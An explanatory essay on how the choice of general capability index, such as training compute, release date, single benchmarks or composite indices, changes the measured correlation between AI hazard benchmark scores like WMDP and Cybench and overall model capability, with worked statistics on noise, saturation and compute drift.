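# How the choice of general capability index affects the measured link between AI hazard scores and overall capability

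## Hazard scores, capability indices and what a correlation between them says

A hazard test measures how much an AI model knows or can do that would help someone cause serious harm. For example, it may test whether the model can answer questions on weapons-relevant biology or break into a computer. A general capability index is a single number that rates a model's overall ability. Researchers often compare the two and report that hazard scores rise with general capability. If the link is dependable, a developer or a government can use it to anticipate a dangerous skill before any model has it. But nobody can observe general capability directly, so each researcher chooses an index to represent it. Different indices rank the same models differently, and the strength of the reported link depends partly on which index the researcher chooses.

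### Two hazard tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a multiple-choice exam for language models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote it with specialists in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The exam has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in another version. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. In one biosecurity question, the model has to pick which of four proteins might make a bacterium more harmful. The score is accuracy, both in the original and in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run copy in a UK government library of AI tests.

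Li and colleagues wrote questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, because questions that taught weapon-making would themselves be a hazard. Their cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of the machine after the break-in, and focus particularly on finding a weakness and writing the code that exploits it. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check the public ones. Two models got about the same accuracy on both sets, which is decent evidence that the public questions track the dangerous knowledge they stand in for. Li and colleagues argue that a low score means a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into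 the steps that a weapon requires.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests practical security skill rather than knowledge, using 40 exercises from four capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, teams of security specialists race to find a secret string (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system. In one exercise, the flag is behind a login page that requires one-time passwords. The supplied files contain a username and password, and a bug in the code that checks the one-time passwords makes it accept a value of the wrong type. The model runs commands on a Linux machine, reading the output of each before issuing the next, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Its score is the share of exercises in which it finds the flag, with no partial credit.

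The competitions also provide a human point of comparison, the fastest team's time on each exercise, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the exercises, and no model working without hints solved one that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) solved all 35 of the exercises Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic no longer considers the test informative about leading models. This is called saturation. Once capable models all score near the maximum, a hazard score cannot rise any further with capability, even if the underlying skill does.

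A Cybench score also depends on the tools a model is given. With three attempts at each exercise, GPT-4o solved between 10% and 17.5% of them, depending on the software that Zhang and colleagues wrapped around it. Such differences in software cause some of the scatter in any plot of hazard against capability.

Neither score measures harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank guide from 2026, compares two experiments. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. A hazard score can rise substantially even when people still lack the materials, equipment or manual skill to make a weapon.

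### Four kinds of capability index

The simplest index is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer used to train the model. It measures an input to training, and two developers can get quite different models from the same amount of compute.

A single benchmark measures output instead. A common choice is MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Such a score is easy to obtain and understand, but it reflects only what that one test covers.

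The first principal component, or PC-1, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. An analyst standardizes the scores on each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among 77 open models on a set of standard benchmarks. They called it "general capability".

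A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks, but it can be calculated even though few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, produces the index and likens it to an IQ test. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from whatever scores exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that a single number does not really capture what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity.

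### Correlation, R² and residual

Suppose that five invented models take a hazard test, and that two indices place them as follows.

| Model | Hazard score | Index 1 | Residual, index 1 | Index 2 | Residual, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 | −2 | 60 | −16 |
| B | 45 | 110 | +3 | 50 | +5 |
| C | 50 | 120 | −2 | 80 | −8 |
| D | 65 | 130 | +3 | 90 | +1 |
| E | 70 | 140 | −2 | 70 | +18 |

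The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Write x for a model's index value, y for its hazard score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

which always falls between −1 and 1. For index 1 the sum on top is 1,000 and the denominator about 1,015, so r is 0.99. For index 2 the denominator is the same but the sum on top is only 600, and r is 0.59. The hazard scores are identical in the two calculations.

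The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Index 1 puts the models in the same order as their hazard scores, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1. Index 2 swaps A with B and drops E to third place, which gives 0.60. The Pearson and Spearman figures nearly agree here, but they can differ. If model E's score on index 1 rises from 140 to 200, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.82 because the points no longer lie near a line, while the Spearman correlation stays at 1 because the order has not changed. Epoch AI uses rank correlations when it compares benchmarks because scores flatten as a benchmark saturates, which makes the relationships nonlinear.

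R² is the share of the variation in hazard scores that a fitted model accounts for. The best straight line for index 1 predicts a hazard score equal to the index minus 68. A model's residual is its actual score minus the predicted one, and

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the average score).

That comes to 0.97 for index 1 and 0.35 for index 2. When a straight line is tested on the points used to fit it, R² is the Pearson correlation squared. On models held back from the fit, R² can be negative, meaning that the line predicts worse than the average would. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from individual benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time.

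Analysts use residuals to judge whether a particular model is unusual. Model E is only two points below the line on index 1 but 18 points above it on index 2. An analyst using index 2 might well conclude that the developer had given the model some special dangerous aptitude, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Residuals from real data can still be informative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They took this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths.

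*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability, gives some reference points for judging how strong a correlation is. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. The correlation between pairs of general capability benchmarks averaged 0.68 across the chat models in the study. The paper treats correlations below 0.40 as low.

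These thresholds assume enough models for a stable correlation, but hazard studies often have few. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, ranked twelve models by hazardous knowledge and by how well they defended against misuse. The rank correlation was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.88. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant in a standard test. If two indices yield correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 with so few models, the difference may be due to chance.

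### The sign of the number

Ren and colleagues recoded every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. This changes little for most safety tests, but it reverses the scale for WMDP, where a model that answers more questions correctly is less safe. Their reported correlation of −87.5% between biosecurity and general capability therefore indicates a strong positive link between capability and hazardous knowledge, or +0.875 if higher scores mean more hazard. A reader who doesn't know the coding rule will take the negative figure to mean that capable models know less about dangerous biology, which is the reverse of the finding.

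The convention affects nothing else of substance. In the table above, recoding would change 0.99 to −0.99 and reverse the sign of each residual, but R² would stay the same.

### What people infer from a strong link, and from a weak one

If hazard scores follow general capability closely, an analyst can forecast them from general progress. Ruan and colleagues made a similar forecast when they predicted how well GPT-4 would do at complex tasks as an agent, using only simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That trend is over time rather than over capability, but in either case a good fit to past models does not rule out a large error on the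 next one, which may be the most important one to forecast.

If the link is strong, a capable model with a low hazard score is unusual and needs explaining. Its developer may have removed the hazardous knowledge, or the model may have the skill but refuse to use it, which scores the same as a failure. Zhang and colleagues saw a few refusals from two Claude models on Cybench, even with a prompt that presented the work as a legitimate security assessment.

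Ren and colleagues also concluded that hazard tests are largely immune to "safetywashing", in which a developer passes off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They argued that making a model larger and more capable raises its hazard score, so a developer who reports a lower WMDP score must have done something other than scale the model.

A weak link supports the opposite policy of measuring the hazard in each model, because general capability is then a poor guide to it. *PropensityBench* (2025) is an example of this reasoning, though it tests what models tend to do with dangerous capabilities rather than whether they have them. It reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, and concludes that propensity is a separate axis from capability. That may be right, but a low correlation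 can also come from a small sample, a saturated test or a poorly chosen index, and public votes are only one possible proxy for capability. The correlation would need to stay low with other indices before one could treat it as a fact about models.

### Correlation and separability

A correlation between hazard scores and general capability describes the models that developers happened to train. If developers all train on similar data and don't try to leave the dangerous parts out, more training will raise every score together, and the correlation will be high whether or not hazardous skill could be separated from general ability. A correlation near 1 therefore does not show that the two are inseparable.

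Researchers can test whether hazardous knowledge is separable from general capability by trying to remove it from a model. Li and colleagues did this with a method they called CUT, which alters a trained model's internal activations on hazardous text while holding them steady on ordinary text. Applied to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although scores dropped sharply on the MMLU topics nearest the hazard, virology and computer security. Someone with the model's weights can also train the removed knowledge back in. Filtering the training data at the start seems to hold up better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found it more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the leading methods applied after training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases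 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the approach has already reached commercial models.

Such models also change the correlation itself. Suppose the developer of model E in the table removes the model's hazardous knowledge and releases the treated copy alongside the original. The copy has the same score of 140 on index 1 but a hazard score of 30. Adding it as a sixth model lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.99 to 0.46, even though the scores of the first five are unchanged.

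## Training compute and release date as the index

Training compute is the one common index that a researcher can calculate without testing the model. The calculation needs only a few facts about the training, but leading developers now publish few of them. Release date, which is public, is the usual substitute. Both indexes rise with capability but misrank some kinds of model.

### Estimating compute

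A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). During training the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Hence the standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training compute can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ren and colleagues used this formula where developers had not published a total, and obtained compute figures for 21 of their 26 chat models.

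When a model's parameter count is secret, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, describes multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train. Epoch AI assumed a share of 30% and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sometimes the analyst has to estimate the hardware too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI inferred a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, partly from satellite images of a data center in Arizona, and a run of 90 to 165 days. The high estimates imply about 4.6 times as much chip time as the low ones.

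Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by the width of their 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. Epoch grades its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative.

Analysts nearly always take the logarithm of compute. Models can differ in compute by factors of thousands, and each tenfold increase seems to add about the same amount of capability. Ho and colleagues write this as

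capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the return on extra compute and b stands for everything else that makes a model better. They estimate k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. On their scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Taking the logarithm leaves the order of the models alone, so it can change a Pearson correlation but not a Spearman one.

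Random errors in compute estimates pull the measured correlation toward zero, most strongly when the models have similar compute. Suppose the true correlation between log compute and a hazard score is 0.90, and every compute figure is graded "likely". The measured correlation would be about 0.77 if the models' true compute has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, but only about 0.40 if the standard deviation is a factor of two. Leading models can be at least that close together. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

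### Scaled compute

Raw training compute overstates the capability of small models. Because these models are cheap to run, developers often train them on far more text than would make the best use of the compute, and the extra compute adds less capability than it would in a larger model.

In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI corrected for this with "scaled" compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who use the correction in forecasting benchmark scores, set out the calculation. It starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

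loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The analyst calculates the model's loss, then finds the N and D that would reach the same loss with the least compute. The scaled figure is 6ND, calculated with these new values.

The 2022 constants give the 8-billion-parameter model above the same loss as a model with about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens. The larger model would need about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so this adjustment halves the smaller model's compute figure. Other researchers have since refined the constants, and the exact ratio is debatable. At Ho and colleagues' slope, a halving corresponds to only 0.12 capability units. That is enough to matter in a plot that mixes small and large models, but compute has other errors several times as large.

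### What the number leaves out

Better algorithms and cleaner data get more capability out of the same amount of training compute. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds the two comparable on several benchmarks and credits the careful pruning and selection of OLMo's data. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, OLMo 3 scores 78.1% in the report, while every other model in the comparison scores above 91%.

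Some of the compute used to produce a model goes into training or running other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual training compute figure includes the student's run but not the teacher's. Developers also train models on text generated by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

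Rules differ on what counts as training compute. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation, but President Biden's executive order on AI did not, and Epoch AI's estimates don't. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher model and data curation. Two analysts can therefore publish different totals for the same model without either being wrong.

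Post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned to predict text, causes a larger problem. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found very efficient ways to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, with less than 10% extra compute. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. At Ho and colleagues' slope, 10% more compute should add 0.016 capability units. On their index, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, about thirty times as much.

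Part of that gain comes from computation at the time of use, since o1 also thinks for longer before it answers. Tools and surrounding software matter too. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and got about 33%, while the best public system built on the same model, and so with the same training compute, reached 62.2%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to use. A hazard test run with a generous budget can therefore give a model a score well above what its training compute predicts.

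### How fast compute drifts

Because methods and data keep improving, a given amount of compute yields more capability each year. To measure this change, Ho and colleagues first estimated k within three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in their capability mostly reflect compute. With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. They excluded distilled models because a distilled model's own training accounts for only part of the compute behind it. At this rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

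The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1× to 50× a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly fall of about 4×, whereas LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20×. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

If two models have equal compute but are released two years apart, the newer one has 6 × 6 = 36 times the effective compute at a growth rate of 6× a year. This means the older methods would need 36 times as many operations to match it. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 36, about 3.58, by 0.168 gives a difference of 0.6 capability units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A plot of hazard against compute places both models at the same horizontal position. If the newer one has a higher hazard score, as one would expect, it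 will appear to have a special aptitude for the hazard.

Other estimates of the yearly fall differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6×, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites 3–60×. The top of that range matches the estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. With Ho and colleagues' slope, the two-year gap would be about 0.16 units using Gundlach's estimate and 1.4 using MIRI's.

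These authors are partly measuring different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which Gundlach's figure excludes by design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. If that is right, no single rate of progress will fit both the largest models and small ones.

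An analyst could still multiply each model's compute by 6 for every year of later release, but no correction based on dates can account for differences between developers at the same time. Ho and colleagues point to GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 and which performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Based on compute alone, Grok 4 should be 0.27 units ahead, but GPT-5 is 0.14 units ahead on their index. If the difference in compute reflected a month of general progress, compute efficiency would be improving by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. A more sensible explanation is that the two companies trained their models differently. The same reversal appears among OpenAI's own models, since GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on many tasks, including coding.

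Drift can weaken or strengthen the measured link between hazard and compute. Among models with similar compute but different release dates, it adds unexplained scatter and weakens the correlation. But in a sample where the newer models are also larger, the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of better methods, so the link looks stronger and steeper unless the analyst removes the shared time trend. This effect raised Ho and colleagues' estimate of k from 0.168 to 0.22 when they used all their models at once instead of estimating within families.

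### Why researchers still use compute

Compute has an advantage over any index built from test scores because it cannot share questions with a hazard test. When a general index includes a cybersecurity benchmark, some of its correlation with a cybersecurity hazard score comes from that overlap. Developers also cannot inflate a model's compute by training it on questions like those in the test, and compute never saturates. Epoch AI adds that developers roughly settle the amount before training begins, that outsiders can audit it afterward, and that it is comparable across organizations.

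Some compute figures, however, are themselves derived from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's training, it sometimes fits curves to the benchmark scores of models with known compute, then estimates the compute that would explain the model's own scores. Epoch AI obtained its figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this way. A study that compares hazard scores with such figures is in effect comparing one set of test scores with another. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these figures from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field that identifies them.

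Correcting compute for drift also reintroduces some dependence on benchmark scores, because Ho and colleagues derived the 6× rate from 38 benchmarks, including Cybench. The dependence is slight, since a single rate applied to every model carries almost no information about any one benchmark.

### Disclosure in 2026

The main practical obstacle to using training compute as an index is that companies often don't disclose it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although they had also made the criteria stricter. Stricter criteria don't explain why AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency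 Index* (2025), lists six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size.

As of 2026, Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The standard formula for compute uses parameter count and dataset size, and the hardware method uses training duration among other inputs. Outsiders still estimate compute. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But compute is now least certain for frontier models, which are also the most likely to have new dangerous skills. A researcher who uses only published figures will end up with a sample made up largely of open or older models.

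### Release date as a substitute

Pimpale and colleagues gave up on compute for this reason and used release date instead to forecast scores on Cybench and two other tests of AI agents. Release date is public for almost every model and, like compute, contains no benchmark content. It doesn't directly affect what a model can do, but it works as an index because the factors that do have been growing steadily.

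Release date mainly reflects two trends, growth in training compute and gains in efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5× a year and efficiency has improved 2–6× a year. A year's difference in release date therefore represents roughly 10 to 30 times more effective compute. In Ho and colleagues' units, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 and a year of better methods adds about 0.30, for a total of 0.57. The leading models in their data improved by 0.55 a year. The calculation explains this improvement less well than the close match suggests, because many of the best models used little more compute than GPT-4 and gained more from post-training.

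Release date works well as a capability index for frontier models because their developers compete closely and have access to similar hardware and ideas. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026 puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The three leading models are within 4 points of each other, but all are at least 12 points above GPT-5, which came out about a year earlier.

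Release date is a poor index of capability for small models, since a developer can release one on any day at almost any level of capability. Meta released the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same day, but they score 4.58 and 1.10 on Ren and colleagues' capability scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by somewhat less than a year, so release date overstates a new one's capability by up to that much. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their four predictors on all models rather than just frontier ones, date was the least accurate. Hazard studies often rely on small open models because they are cheap to test, and in such a sample a weak correlation between hazard and date may reflect the mix of model sizes more than the hazard.

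The capability gained per year also changes. Ho and colleagues' best-fitting trend for frontier models has a break in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. They are cautious about the break because their method often raised false alarms on simulated data with no acceleration. If the break is real, a year before it brought about as much progress as six months after it, and a straight line fitted to hazard scores by date will be too steep for the early models and too shallow for the recent ones. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of release.

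Residuals are harder to interpret when the index is release date than when it is a measure of the models themselves. A model whose hazard score is well above the trend for its date may be unusually good at the dangerous task, or it may be more capable overall than its contemporaries. Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in cybersecurity is compatible with either explanation. An analyst needs the model's results on tests unrelated to the hazard to distinguish between them.

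## A single benchmark or preference rating as the index

A test score measures the model itself, unlike training compute or a release date. Many analysts use just one test because developers publish its result when they release the model.

MMLU, long the usual choice, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA Diamond is narrower and harder. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that it has 198 science questions, on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score only 34% even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than 100 subjects. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, which should not be answerable with a quick internet search.

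A preference rating is based on human votes. LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, uses the Elo system from chess to turn its visitors' votes into ratings.

### How noise weakens the link

A model's score would change somewhat, and sometimes a lot, if someone tested it again with other questions or a different prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested two small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two.

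The reliability of a measurement is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

Noise in a test score weakens a correlation just as errors in compute estimates do. Statisticians call this attenuation, and its size follows from a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of hazard test × reliability of index).

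Suppose the true correlation between a hazard and general capability is 0.9, and the hazard test has a reliability of 0.9. The measured correlation will be 0.83 if the capability index has a reliability of 0.95, but 0.66 if the index has a reliability of 0.6, even with the same models and hazard scores.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the sample. The standard error of a test score is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For GPQA Diamond, this is 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. In a sample of old and new models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is at least 0.97, so this noise hardly matters. Among frontier models scoring near 95%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliability falls to about 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.9 would be measured as roughly 0.6.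 These figures slightly overstate the problem, because the models all answer the same questions and so share some of the sampling error.

An analyst who knows both reliabilities can run the formula backward to estimate the true correlation. If the reliabilities are poorly estimated, the result can be nonsense. Li and Ni tried the correction on two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, and got correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of 100 image categories. Their own procedure applies the correction only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula, which is exact for Pearson correlations, is only approximate for rank correlations.

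It also assumes that errors in the two measurements are independent, and refusals can break this assumption. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters blocked many science questions before they reached the model. Vals AI, a testing company, recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The filters also blocked nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. If an analyst counts refusals as failures on both a hazard test and GPQA Diamond, this model will score low on both, and the shared error will usually strengthen the correlation.

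### Floors, ceilings and the logit transform

Scores on a test usually follow an S-curve as models improve. A model that is too weak for the questions scores near the floor, which is 25% on a four-option exam. A strong enough model scores near the ceiling, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Near either end, a large difference in capability has almost no effect on the score. On some older tests, wrong official answers and ambiguous questions account for much of the remaining error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of models' apparent errors. On eight benchmarks, flaws in the benchmark caused at least three-quarters of these errors.

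The usual repair is the logit transform,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 53% is worth 0.12 logits, whereas a rise from 95% to 98% is worth 0.95. Ho and colleagues treat the logit of one test score as roughly a one-benchmark version of their own index, and found that the GPQA Diamond version predicts time horizons fairly well.

The curved relation between capability and test score lowers a correlation only slightly on its own. If five models, evenly spaced in capability, score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on the index test while their hazard scores rise evenly from 30 to 70, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 with raw scores and 1 with logits. The Spearman correlation is 1 either way.

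Loss of separation is more damaging, and the logit cannot undo it because the transform stretches the noise along with the signal. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 0.14 logits at a score of 50% but 0.38 logits at 96.3%, the highest score as of October 2026. A perfect score has no finite logit. The result also depends heavily on the ceiling the analyst assumes. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 95.3% are 0.25 logits apart if the ceiling is 100%. If 3% of the questions are faulty and the real ceiling is 97%, the gap is 0.90 logits.

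### Tests that still separate frontier models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on a benchmark by a deliberately high estimate of that gap's standard error. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

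Scores from the second half of 2026 show that some well-known tests have little room left for higher scores. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis; OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*; Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work; and Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's figures for HLE.

| Test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) | GPT-6 Astra 99.9% | OpenAI |
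| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | GPT-6 Astra 98% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| HLE, without tools | Claude Fable 5.1 60.9%, Claude Fable 5 57.8%, Claude Opus 5 56.6% | Vellum |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | GPT-6 Astra 33.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 26.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5 10.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6%, GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2% | Surge AI |

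The one-point gap on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its composite index in September because it considered the test saturated. Several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). An analyst who uses MMLU may have to leave these newer models out.

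HLE is not yet saturated, but the three Claude models in the table score within 1.4 points of each other when they use tools. GDP.pdf spreads models more widely, but it has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of each score could be nearly 5 points. DAYJOB scores are close to the minimum, and the benchmark would be useless for comparing small open models because most of them would presumably score zero.

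A test can quickly go from too hard to too easy to distinguish models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that when Artificial Analysis adopted CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the best model solved 11.6% and several solved none. The firm's current index uses only a hard subset of 40 problems from a revised version.

Like Cybench, the hazard test ExploitBench has saturated. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the related ExploitGym, the scores are 42.4% and 30.3%, so that test can still measure improvement.

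### Training aimed at the test

Once a test becomes a standard measure of capability, developers have a reason to train for it. They can train the model on similar questions, or the test questions themselves may end up in the training data. Either raises the model's index value without a matching rise in hazardous skill. On a plot of hazard against capability, the model moves to the right and its residual falls, so it looks safer than other models of the same apparent ability. If some developers do this more than others, the correlation weakens.

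It is hard to say how much of the published scores this accounts for. Akhtar and colleagues found somewhat more saturation among older benchmarks, which fits with years of repeated optimization, but the trend was not statistically significant and their data could not establish the cause. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40%, specifically to prevent gaming.

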